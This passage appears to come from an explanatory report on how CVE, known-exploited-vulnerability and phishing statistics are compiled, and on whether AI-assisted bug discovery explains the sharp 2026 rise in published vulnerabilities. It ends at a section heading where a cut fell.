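# Generative AI and the statistics on software vulnerabilities, exploitation and phishing, 2022 to 2026

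## What the figures count, and how a change could be traced to AI

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program or device that lets someone break its security, for example by reading private data or taking over the machine. Exploiting a vulnerability means using it in an attack. Phishing targets people instead, with deceptive messages meant to get them to reveal a password, make a payment or click on something harmful. Governments, security companies and volunteers publish figures on vulnerabilities, exploitation and phishing, which organisations use to decide what to repair first.

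Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code. It became widely available in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next). Models that write code can also look for mistakes in it, and models that write letters can write fraudulent ones, so attackers and defenders both had reasons to use them. By late 2026 the number of published software flaws was rising steeply, and AI was an obvious possible cause. But none of the public figures is a direct count of flaws or attacks, and any of them can change because people have changed how they collect the data.

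### From a mistake in the code to a public record

A programmer's mistake in a web server may go unnoticed for years before one of the maker's own engineers, an outside researcher, a criminal or a spy finds it. A researcher will usually tell the maker privately, and the two often agree on an embargo, meaning they keep the flaw secret while the maker writes a patch (a corrected version of the software). A criminal or a spy tells nobody. At this stage, the flaw does not appear in any public figure.

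A flaw that is about to become public needs an identifier. A CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a publicly listed software or hardware flaw that has one, such as CVE-2025-14847 for a flaw in the database MongoDB, and is the usual unit for counting vulnerabilities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors the CVE Program and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it, but CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a CNA may be a software vendor, an open-source project, a coordination centre, a research group or a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for reported flaws).

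The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) determine how many CVEs a batch of bugs produces. Flaws that the maker could fix independently should get separate identifiers, but products that contain the same faulty code share one. A CNA should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and should lean towards assigning one if, after an honest effort, it cannot settle whether something is a vulnerability. CNAs can later reject a published record, for instance as a duplicate. The Program advises against identifiers for products that were never publicly available, such as software a bank writes for its own staff. CISA told federal agencies in August 2026 that the CVE list is not comprehensive, and gave the example of web application flaws, which are often specific to one service.

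A monthly CVE total is therefore the number of records that CNAs published in that month. A flaw found in March may appear in June. For this reason, *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a public explorer of CVE data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, plots publication dates rather than discovery dates. The year in a CVE identifier is even less precise, since a CNA may use the year of disclosure, publication or reservation, so a count by identifier year will not quite match a count by publication date.

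Two scores help people rank CVEs. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by the harm it could do and how hard it is to attack; 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days and is updated daily. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research arm, contrasts a flaw scored 9.8 on CVSS that nobody exploits with one scored 7.2 that attackers are already using. More critical CVEs in a year means more potential harm, and higher EPSS scores mean a higher predicted chance of exploitation, but neither score counts actual attacks.

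The CNA often supplies the CVSS score. The standards agency NIST maintains the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a copy of the CVE list, and for years aimed to add its own score and a list of affected products to every record. NIST (2026) gave up that aim on 15 April 2026 because it could not keep pace with submissions, even after enriching nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025. It still lists every CVE but now fully enriches only priority groups. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) identifies these as flaws with known exploitation, flaws that affect US federal systems and flaws in critical software. NIST also does not routinely add a second score where the CNA has already given one.

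A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available. An n-day is a flaw that attackers exploit after its disclosure or patch, so the victims are organisations that have not yet updated. Time-to-exploit is the delay between a flaw's disclosure or patch and the first known attack on it, and this figure has serious biases of its own.

### Which exploited flaws reach a list

Exploitation "in the wild" means use in a real attack, as opposed to a test or a demonstration. The best-known list of such flaws is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, or KEV, which the agency started in late 2021 alongside a directive that obliges federal civilian agencies to fix every listed flaw by a deadline. Its former section chief, Tod Beardsley, in *KEVology*, gives four conditions for entry, and a flaw must meet all of them:

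- It has a CVE identifier.
- A reasonable remedy exists, usually a patch, sometimes a changed setting or the retirement of the product.
- CISA has evidence of actual exploitation, which it has seen itself or received through channels it trusts.
- The flaw matters to US federal civilian interests, a phrase that CISA reads broadly enough to take in critical infrastructure and some allied governments.

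CISA's published criteria include only the first three, which CISA (2026) repeated when it launched a public nomination form in May. Beardsley ran the catalogue, so his account of the fourth deserves weight. It also fits Cisco Talos's complaint that KEV is conservative and limited to what US federal bodies can see.

The remedy condition keeps some exploited flaws off the list. Attackers have used the Windows flaw known as BlackLotus, but Beardsley reports that it was still not listed in early 2026, because protecting against it takes unusual effort and CISA could not realistically tell agencies to stop using Windows. Very new flaws may be listed late for the same reason, which would affect counts of zero-days.

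To meet the evidence condition, CISA accepts attempted exploitation as well as successful exploitation. Running malicious code against a honeypot (a decoy that defenders set up to attract attacks) counts, as does running it against a machine that turns out not to have the flaw. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines doesn't count, and neither does publishing proof-of-concept code, which is meant to show that a flaw can be exploited and may not work. A KEV entry therefore shows that somebody made a serious attempt to exploit the flaw, but not whether anyone was harmed.

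Beardsley counted 1,488 entries on 14 January 2026. Only 483 of them, about a third, would let an attacker straight into a network without a login or any action by the victim. Among the last dozen flaws that CISA added in 2025, one had an identifier from 2018 and another from 2023, so the flaws added in a year are not the same as those newly exploited that year.

VulnCheck, a private company, keeps a larger list, the VulnCheck KEV. According to Beardsley's comparison, this list does not require a flaw to have a patch or other remedy, or to be relevant to federal agencies, and VulnCheck often adds a flaw close to when evidence of exploitation surfaces. CISA has good reason to wait for firm evidence because each of its entries forces more than 100 federal agencies to act, whereas VulnCheck's customers may ignore an entry they doubt. The same wave of attacks could therefore produce a sharp rise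 on VulnCheck's list and a modest, later one on CISA's.

### Three things inside every count

Any of these figures is roughly a product of three quantities:

recorded count = real events × share that someone notices × share that the rules let in

In a hypothetical year, attackers exploit 1,000 flaws, defenders notice 40 per cent of them, and the list's keepers accept half of those, which gives 200 entries. If defenders notice 60 per cent the next year and nothing else changes, the count rises to 300. That is a 50 per cent rise in "exploited vulnerabilities", even though attackers exploited no more flaws than before.

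Each factor has changed by itself since 2022. The nomination form may bring CISA evidence it would otherwise have missed. The number of organisations able to issue CVEs, known as CNAs, has also grown, so more people now publish records as part of their job. It passed 400 in 2024 and 460 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025), and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, put it at 510 in 2026. The largest single distortion probably came from Linux, the open-source operating system. Its developers became a CNA in February 2024 and then, Epoch AI notes, assigned CVEs to thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025 without any change in the code's safety.

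Missing scores distort severity figures in a less visible way. In Epoch AI's data, 942 of the 1,986 CVEs from January 2022 have no usable CVSS score, compared with 68 of 4,249 in January 2025. Over the same three years, the number of flaws rated "high" in that data almost tripled, from 484 to 1,427. Some of that growth must come from people entering scores they used to leave out.

Most flaws that a new search method finds were already in the code. If AI tools find them, the middle factor in the formula for published flaws rises while the first stays the same, so even a jump in CVEs clearly caused by AI would not show that software had become worse.

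Phishing has no equivalent of the CVE identifier, so the figures depend on what victims report and what mail filters catch. The same three factors apply, but each is harder to measure.

### How AI could move the figures

Defenders can use AI to find flaws, and CVE totals go up when they report those flaws and CNAs publish them. In the longer run, exploitation might fall if the owners of the software install the patches, because attackers would lose flaws they could have used.

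Attackers can search for flaws with the same tools, but they do not report what they find. Those flaws become public only when a defender catches an attack, so these searches would add zero-days to the exploitation lists after a delay and would barely change the CVE total.

Attackers can also exploit flaws that others have found. Comparing the code before and after a patch shows where the flaw was, but turning that into a working attack used to take skilled labour. If AI does part of that labour, these "n-day" attacks should arrive sooner and cover more flaws. When CISA (2026) issued a new patching directive in June, it raised the concern that AI may further narrow the time defenders have. Hans de Vries, ENISA's chief cybersecurity and operations officer, said this was already happening. Neither statement included a measurement.

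AI-written code would affect CVE totals more slowly. Programmers now accept a great deal of code from models, and some of it has flaws, which would raise the totals months or years later. This applies only to code in publicly available products, because most flaws in the private systems that companies build for themselves would not be added to the CVE list.

AI-written lures would affect the phishing figures but not the vulnerability figures. Attackers could use AI to send more messages or to write better ones. More messages raise the volume that filters record, while better messages raise the losses per message and may lower the recorded volume if filters fail to recognise them.

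Finally, AI could distort the figures by producing fluent reports of flaws that do not exist, or exploit code that does nothing. Maintainers then spend time rejecting these submissions. Because CNAs should lean towards assigning an identifier in unclear cases, some false reports may enter the CVE list and stay there until someone disputes them. Large numbers of bad reports can also slow the handling of good ones and so reduce a month's count.

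Several of these routes push the same figure in opposite directions, so a flat line does not prove that AI had no effect. AI could have improved attack and defence equally, but that claim needs evidence beyond the flat line.

### Five tests

No single observation settles whether AI moved a figure. These five tests, used together, get closer.

1. Timing. The change should follow the release of a model able to cause it, after a plausible delay for embargoes and publication. Alone this is weak evidence, because AI companies now release models so often that almost any jump falls shortly after one.

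2. A break in the trend. NIST reports that CVE submissions grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, which works out at about 29 per cent a year. Another year of 30 per cent growth would be no sign of anything new. The growth has to depart from its earlier path.

3. Presence where people used AI and absence where they did not. If a model caused a rise, the products it examined should show the rise and comparable products should not. Epoch AI's separate counts for 21 large vendors and open-source projects make a rough comparison possible. It will only be rough, since the organisations with early access to the strongest models tend also to have large security teams and widely used software.

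4. Direct labels. A CVE record may credit an AI tool, and that is the closest thing to a confession in this field. But the CVE Program makes the credits field optional and forbids credits in the description, so a missing credit means little. In the other direction, a company that sells an AI tool gains from crediting it generously. GCVE (2026), a decentralised alternative to the CVE scheme, has been updating its guidance on recording AI provenance, which may help in time. Attackers, of course, label nothing, and evidence about them has to come from investigators or from the AI companies whose services they used.

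5. Survival after the removal of other causes. Take out the Linux records, the new CNAs and the backfilling (new identifiers for flaws that were already public elsewhere), and see what is left. For recent exploitation figures there is also right-censoring to allow for: attackers have not yet had time to exploit this year's flaws late, so this year's flaws look as if attackers reach them faster than they do.

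The fifth test matters most, and it requires the most judgement because someone has to decide what to subtract. A rise that passes it and shows the right pattern across products is hard to explain without AI, even if few of the records credit an AI model.

### The dates to test against

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much more capable model |
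| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code, a tool with which its models edit and run code |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, which can find vulnerabilities on its own, and offers it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
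| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5-cyber and starts a similar programme for trusted partners |

The 2026 release dates, which come from Epoch AI, matter most for flaw-finding, but they only roughly mark when a model could have begun to affect the figures. Anthropic and its partners were using Mythos Preview to find bugs before 7 April, so some of its effect may already be in the March figures. Three releases also fell within 31 days, so timing cannot separate Anthropic's contribution from OpenAI's.

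The organisations that keep the vulnerability records changed their procedures during the same months. NIST changed its scoring practice on 15 April, eight days after the Mythos announcement. CISA opened its nomination form on 21 May and replaced the directive behind KEV on 10 June, and the CVE Program's revised rules for CNAs took effect on 25 August. A sudden shift in an NVD severity chart in April 2026 could therefore come from either Mythos or NIST's new scoring practice.

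## The number of published vulnerabilities

CNAs published 24,647 CVEs in 2022 and 47,801 in 2025, by Epoch AI's count of the CVE Program's records. In the first eleven months of 2026 they published 106,057, which is 2.5 times as many as in the same months of 2025.

| Period | CVEs published | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
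| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| January to November 2026 | 106,057 | +150% |

NVD totals are slightly higher than Epoch AI's. *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a post by the security software vendor DefectDojo based on NVD data, gives 15,074 CVEs for September 2026, compared with Epoch AI's 14,922, and 40,704 for 2024, compared with 39,718. These differences of 1 to 3 per cent are small relative to a rise of 150 per cent.

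Almost all of the growth in 2026 came after the winter. In January, CNAs published only 26 more CVEs than in January 2025.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1.0 |
| February | 3,671 | 4,417 | 1.2 |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | 1.5 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | 1.4 |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 1.7 |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | 2.1 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 2.6 |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 3.5 |
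| September | 4,312 | 14,922 | 3.5 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | 4.0 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 5.7 |

The November ratio exaggerates the rise because November 2025 was an unusually low month. October's fourfold rise is a better measure. The total grew by 14 to 26 per cent a month from May to October, then by 1 per cent in November. It is too early to tell whether growth had only paused, or whether easily found flaws were starting to run out or CNAs were reaching the limit of what they could process.

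### 2022 to 2025: more organisations issuing CVEs

The number of vulnerabilities published each year nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing by about 25 per cent a year. That is no faster than the growth in submissions since 2020, and there is no obvious sign of AI in the annual figures. Growth was slowest in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and fastest in 2024, when the Linux developers began to issue their own CVEs.

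That change had a large effect because almost any bug fix in the Linux kernel can lead to a CVE (SC Media, *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs*, 2026). The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the machine's memory and hardware, so a great many ordinary bugs in it can crash the machine or expose data. Any weakness that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability counts as a vulnerability. The security company Trend Micro (2026) reports more than 5,800 kernel CVEs, many for fixes where nobody has demonstrated a security impact. The developers also fixed such bugs before February 2024, but mostly without assigning them CVE numbers.

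Plugins for WordPress, the software that runs a large share of the world's websites, were another big source. Patchstack, a company that issues CVEs for them, published 3,219 in the first four months of 2025, a fifth of the world total, according to Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026). Five CNAs (Patchstack, MITRE, VulDB, Linux and GitHub) published about half of the world total, so a change at one of them can shift it. This happened in November 2025, when the total was about a quarter lower than a year earlier. Gooding, in *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*, attributed part of the fall to an internal migration at Patchstack.

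GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, acts as a CNA for the projects it hosts. It published 1,297 CVEs in 2022 and 2,903 in 2025, according to its *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. Over the same period, the number of organisations using its CVE service for the first time rose from 328 to 679 a year. Projects may have had vulnerabilities before they received their first CVE, so part of the increase may reflect more reporting.

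Counts from large vendors, which have numbered their own flaws for years, have been steadier. *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* (Poleg, 2026) followed twenty of them and found their counts roughly flat through 2022 and 2023, with a slow rise in 2024 and 2025. These companies had the money and staff to use AI tools early, so their counts should have risen sooner if AI had been finding serious flaws in large numbers before 2026.

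### January to April 2026: GitHub, VulnCheck and backfilling

The growth in early 2026 at first looked like another change in record-keeping. Jerry Gamblin, a vulnerability researcher who also works on CVE forecasts for FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, broke down that year's first four months of published CVEs by CNA.

| CNA | Jan–Apr 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
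| GitHub (for the projects it hosts) | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Google Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |

GitHub and VulnCheck together published 4,339 more CVEs than a year earlier. Epoch AI's total for all CNAs rose by 4,323 over the same months, so the changes at the other CNAs roughly cancelled out. Gamblin wrote on 5 May that these two organisations accounted for almost all of the excess over his forecast, and that software had not suddenly become less secure.

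Gamblin attributed the growth to backfilling, a deliberate campaign to assign CVEs to flaws in GitHub's catalogue of security advisories that had a GitHub identifier but no CVE. VulnCheck, a "CNA of last resort", was assigning CVEs to flaws that no other CNA had claimed. Gamblin expected the growth to level off once GitHub had worked through its old advisories.

GitHub's own figures fit this account poorly. Researchers can send a project a private report about a flaw that is not yet public. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) shows that these reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Requests for CVEs reached almost 4,000 in May, nearly ten times the figure for May 2025. Private reports are new submissions from outsiders, so a campaign to number old advisories would not increase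 the number of these reports.

The reports came from many people. Madison Oliver Ficorilli, who leads the team that curates GitHub's advisories, said in April that the number of people reporting and the number of projects they reported on had both more than doubled (quoted in Cyber Daily, 2026). No single reporter accounted for more than about 3 per cent of the reports.

VulnCheck's rise also included new findings. Patrick Garrity, a researcher there, wrote in *The First CVE Wave* (2026) that its reporting service had received a large number of submissions, which were mostly worthless at first but later improved noticeably. He does not say how many became CVEs.

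Some of the CVE requests GitHub received could still be for old flaws, because a project's maintainers (the people who look after its code) may ask for a number for an advisory they published years ago. GitHub granted 91 to 94 per cent of requests throughout the surge, about the same share as before or higher. That suggests the requests stayed sound, but it does not measure the quality of the private reports behind them, since maintainers had already discarded the ones they did not believe. More than 1.7 million projects had also switched on private reporting by then, and making it easier to report flaws brings in more reports whatever tools researchers use.

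So backfilling explains part of the spring's growth, and Gamblin's "almost entirely" was probably too strong even then. Poleg notes that the rise at his twenty vendors was already under way in February, two months before the Mythos Preview announcement, so the announcement can't have started it. AI could still be a cause, because Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had been using AI models on its code since February.

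### May to November 2026: the large vendors

From May to November 2026, CNAs published 85,793 CVEs, against 26,428 in the same months of 2025. That difference of 59,365 is 93 per cent of the increase for the year so far, and backfilling cannot account for much of it. Even if every extra CVE from GitHub and VulnCheck between January and April was an old flaw with a new number, and the two kept adding them at the same rate, backfilling would account for about 7,600 CVEs from May to November, or 13 per cent of the increase. Backfilling could have sped up after April, when Gamblin's breakdown ends, but it would have had to run almost eight times as fast to explain the whole increase.

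Organisations that had nothing to backfill provide better evidence. Epoch AI (2026) separately counted only high and critical flaws from 21 notable organisations (17 large vendors and four open-source projects). Before the Mythos Preview announcement, the most they had published in a month was about 490. They published around 1,550 in June and around 2,500 in July. The group includes GitHub only for flaws in its own products, and excludes VulnCheck, VulDB, Patchstack and MITRE.

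This group accounted for more than half of the overall rise. All CNAs together published 5,421 high and critical flaws in July, 3,754 more than in July 2025. The 21 organisations had never published more than about 490 in a month before, so they must have contributed at least 2,000 of that increase.

The multiples are approximate because CNAs revise severity scores after publication. When Epoch AI (2026) first made the comparison, the June count was more than 3.5 times the old record, then about 440. After the revisions, it is just over three times the record. The group also includes Linux, which assigns CVE numbers generously, and this can raise the count. In July the kernel team published 432 CVEs in two days. But Linux has numbered CVEs this way since 2024, so a later jump suggests that its developers are fixing more bugs. By late August the kernel was approaching 2,000 CVEs per release,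 a surge that Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) links to AI models that analyse its code.

The growth in Chrome's count is easier to attribute to AI. Google fixed 433 flaws in one update to the browser in the summer of 2026, against 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). Doug Turner, Chrome's director of engineering, attributed the speed of discovery to better AI models and to the money Google had invested alongside them. Gamblin described Chrome's spring growth as an increased "disclosure cadence", and a vendor can raise its count by announcing flaws that it used to fix quietly. But Turner was talking about discovery, and a change in disclosure could explain an increase of about fortyfold only if Google had previously left a very large number of fixes unannounced. Microsoft's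 July total was also a record, at nearly five times the previous July's.

Oracle, which sells databases and business software, had the most striking increase, and it is the hardest to interpret. Its July 2026 release contained 1,449 fixes, against 309 in July 2025. BeyondMachines (2026) counted 481 in the April release, so most of the rise happened within three months. Oracle (2026) gave AI and "expanded product coverage" as reasons for the size of the July release, so some of the fixes may be for products that earlier releases left out. In May, Oracle began issuing monthly releases in addition to its quarterly ones (*Record-Breaking Patch Day*, 2026). The quarterly releases are cumulative, so adding them to the monthly ones could count some fixes twice.

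Sources disagree on what Oracle's July 2026 patches fixed. Oracle gives 1,434 distinct CVEs. *Oracle July 2026 Critical Patch Update Addresses 1235 CVEs* (snarang, 2026), from the security company Tenable, gives 1,235. *Oracle Critical Patch Update, July 2026 Security Update Review* (Ojha, 2026), from the security company Qualys, gives 1,235 as the number of patches for flaws in code that Oracle did not write, such as the open-source components in its products.

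If 1,235 of the patches were for third-party code, other CNAs will have numbered most of those flaws, and Oracle added few CVEs to the world total. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Patches Over 1,400 Vulnerabilities With Quarterly Security Updates* (2026) instead inferred that Oracle's own staff had probably found most of the flaws, and probably with AI, because Oracle had credited outside researchers with only a few dozen. That inference holds only if the flaws were in Oracle's own code, because Oracle might not credit the people who found a flaw in a third-party component.

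Oracle's patch volume stayed high after July. Kovacs (2026), in *Oracle Patches Over 1,200 Vulnerabilities With October 2026 CPU*, reported 1,295 patches for 1,209 CVEs in October, and Oracle (2026) announced another 652 for November. Oracle's rules changed during 2026, so the Chrome figures are stronger evidence of increased discovery.

CVE totals rose for other vendors too, but AI alone does not neatly explain the pattern. Garrity compared totals for 2026 up to mid-May with the previous year's. They rose 563 per cent for Chrome, 181 per cent for VMware, 170 per cent for Apache and 157 per cent for Mozilla, and the organisations behind all four took part in Project Glasswing. But they also rose 132 per cent for the hardware maker HPE and 114 per cent for the networking company F5, neither of which is among the partners Garrity names. The total for Palo Alto Networks, which he does name,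 rose only 37 per cent.

That pattern makes Glasswing membership a poor way to separate software that people searched with AI from software that they did not. It does not show that Mythos Preview had no effect. Palo Alto had been using the new models for little more than a month, HPE and F5 could have used other models, and outside researchers could have been examining their products. The rise also kept spreading to more companies. A November bulletin from *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities* (2026), compiled by the Czech academic network CESNET, lists 318 fixes from Atlassian, which makes workplace software, and 204 for Chrome.

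Gamblin's position shifted as the figures came in. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), an update he and Éireann Leverett published for FIRST in June attributed the surge to AI-assisted discovery as well as to backlog clearing and wider cataloguing. By then the large vendors had begun to report far more flaws, and cataloguing could not explain that increase.

Since backfilling explains little of the increase, the main remaining explanation is that people are finding many more flaws. AI is the obvious reason, but its effect is hard to separate from that of increased effort. Epoch AI notes that some of the spike may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. A company that hears that a model can find its flaws will probably assign more engineers to the search, and they could have found some of those flaws in 2024 if they had been asked to look.

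### Whether the average flaw has become less severe

A common argument is that most of the extra CVEs are trivial. Trend Micro, citing an analysis of NVD data by the security company Zafran, reports that the share of CVEs rated critical fell from about 13 per cent in 2024 to about 7 per cent in 2025, and describes it as "trending lower" in 2026. Gamblin also described most of the growth at GitHub and VulnCheck as low-severity advisories.

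Epoch AI's severity columns do not support the claim for 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws, share of all CVEs | 9.5% | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| High or critical, share of all CVEs | 44.2% | 41.0% | 50.4% |
| High or critical, number | 17,567 | 19,605 | 53,500 |
| No usable score, share of all CVEs | 5.6% | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The critical share fell by about one percentage point in 2025, rather than halving, and in 2026 it rose above its 2024 level. In the first eleven months of 2026, there were three times as many high and critical flaws as in the same months of 2025, so serious flaws grew faster than the total. Even from January to April, when backfilling was most plausible, the high and critical share was 47 per cent, up from 43 per cent a year earlier.

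The two sources probably differ because their severity scores come from different organisations. Epoch AI uses the CNA's score where there is one and fills the gaps with third-party scores. The Zafran analysis used the NVD, which fully analysed only about 28 per cent of new CVEs in 2025. If 120 of 1,000 flaws are critical and analysts score all of them, the critical share is 12 per cent. If they score a random half and leave the rest in the total, the share drops to about 6 per cent. It is unclear whether Zafran calculated the share this way, but if it did, a growing backlog would produce a fall like the one it found.

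A change in the mix of organisations issuing CVEs also weakens Epoch AI's figures. By Tenable's count, 18 per cent of Oracle's July patches were critical and 53 per cent high severity. When companies like Oracle publish more, the overall share of serious flaws rises even if each company's flaws are no more severe on average. The increase in 2026 is therefore good evidence against the claim that the new CVEs are trivial, but weaker evidence that flaws in general have become more dangerous.

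The sceptics may still be right about late 2026. The share of vulnerabilities rated high or critical peaked at 57 per cent in August and fell to 46 per cent in November. The number of critical flaws fell from 1,814 to 1,439 over the same period, while the monthly total of vulnerabilities grew by 41 per cent. Late scoring could explain part of the drop in the share, since 9 per cent of November's records had no usable score, compared with 6 per cent of August's, but the share still falls from 61 to 51 per cent without those records. Perhaps the first intensive searches of each product found the worst flaws, and later searches are finding what remains.

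### What the NVD cutback did to severity data

The NVD's decision on 15 April 2026 to no longer analyse every CVE makes these comparisons harder. Its backlog had been growing since early 2024, and submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

An NVD record could once carry NIST's severity rating beside the CNA's, but since the cutback most new flaws have only the CNA's. Suppose a vendor rates a flaw 8.1 (high) and NIST's analysts would have rated it 9.1 (critical). A chart of NIST's scores would have included it among the critical flaws in March but would have no score for it in May. A chart that switched to the vendor's score would include it as high, and so show one critical flaw fewer. If NIST tended to score lower than vendors, the switch would tend to increase the number of critical flaws instead.

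NIST moved every unanalysed CVE that the NVD had published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, so many of the gaps in the 2024 and 2025 figures may never be filled. It also no longer re-examines a record after every amendment, but only when it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis.

Epoch AI's series is less exposed to these changes, because it uses the CVE Program's records and gives preference to the CNA's score throughout. The share of CVEs without a usable score in that series rose from 4 per cent in April to 10 per cent in May, but fell back to 3 per cent in June. NIST's new rules therefore cannot have caused the rise in high and critical flaws over the summer.

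## Vulnerabilities credited to AI

By July 2026, 1,061 CVEs had been credited to AI, either in the CVE record or in a researcher's account of the discovery. That is about 3 per cent of the 34,903 that CNAs published in the first half of the year. Crediting AI is voluntary, so the figure is a minimum.

### The two lists

The figure of 1,061 comes from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), for which Patrick Garrity merged two lists. He had started the first in April to track CVEs credited to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Soon afterwards, the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative launched the second, which covers AI-assisted discovery more generally.

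When VulnCheck first published Garrity's list in mid-April, it had 40 entries: 28 flaws in Firefox, nine in the encryption library wolfSSL, and one each in NGINX Plus, FreeBSD and OpenSSL. One of the Firefox credits lists seven people "using Claude", which doesn't make clear how much of the work the model did.

Naveen Sunkavally used Claude to find a flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ messaging software after a couple of basic prompts. Garrity quotes Sunkavally's estimate that the discovery was 80 per cent Claude and 20 per cent "gift-wrapping by a human". Sunkavally also said that most of what Claude found in other code was not worth reporting as a CVE. A professional who was already hunting for flaws might have found this one, or a different one, without Claude, so a CVE credited to AI does not always add to the total.

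A stricter count in *The Mythos Hype Index* (Kjoelen, 2026) gave a much lower figure. Fewer than 200 CVEs published between 2 February and 12 May explicitly credited a language model, about 1 per cent of the total for that period. Kjoelen, the security chief at Barracuda, had estimated that the share would be 12.8 per cent if predictions of an AI-driven flood were on track, and he concluded that the flood had not arrived. He expected it to appear first in the credits, then in the number of CVEs and last in the speed of attacks. That order was wrong, since the monthly total in June was twice that of a year earlier, while the credited share for the half-year was still only 3 per cent, even on the longer merged list.

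### Firefox and curl

Mozilla has been unusually open about its use of AI. Firefox 148, released in February 2026, fixed 22 flaws that Claude had helped to find. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 that Mozilla found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The stronger model is the obvious reason for this twelvefold increase, but Mozilla also put more effort into the search, saying its team worked on it "around the clock" from February, so comparing the two releases doesn't show how much the model added.

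These fixes added very little to the CVE total. Mozilla published 176 CVEs for all its products from January to April, fewer than the number of flaws it fixed in that April release alone. It must have grouped many of those flaws under shared identifiers or left some without one. The number of AI-credited CVEs can therefore be far smaller than the number of AI-credited flaws.

The results were much poorer for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team accepted one. The others were false alarms or bugs with no effect on security. Curl is one of the most heavily tested programs, so there was less left to find. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, says earlier AI tools had already led to hundreds of bug fixes. If those were ordinary bugs, almost none of the fixes would appear in a list of CVEs either.

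### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's public dashboard lists the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. It leaves out what partners in Project Glasswing, such as Google and Microsoft, find in their own products, though people often treat it as the project's whole output. In May, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic and its partners together reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the dashboard could include only some of them.

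| Flaws found by Claude in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 1,611 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude found, before anyone checked it. The ledger lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later verify that the published details match the original finding.

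VulnCheck criticized these figures in July. Of the 23,019 findings, 126 had become published CVEs and attackers had exploited one, in the publishing platform Ghost. Garrity called AI-assisted discovery overhyped relative to the evidence. The ledger had not grown since its launch, and more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline.

The figures had improved by 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) counted 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, although one finding can have both. Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the reported flaws, compared with 6 per cent in May. Human review is the bottleneck. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 candidates, and about 28,000 had neither gone through that review nor gone straight to a maintainer. The small number of CVEs in July therefore mostly reflected how slowly people can verify and fix flaws.

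The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they checked. This rate probably overstates the quality of the unchecked candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity. Its definition of a confirmed finding includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Another 3,225 findings went directly to maintainers with no independent check.

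Even so, Anthropic's search cannot explain much of the growth in CVEs. If all 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by November became CVEs, they would make up 8 per cent of the year's increase to that month. Any larger effect of AI would have to come from vendors that search their own code and from the many outside researchers who now use these models.

### What the credits miss and what they inflate

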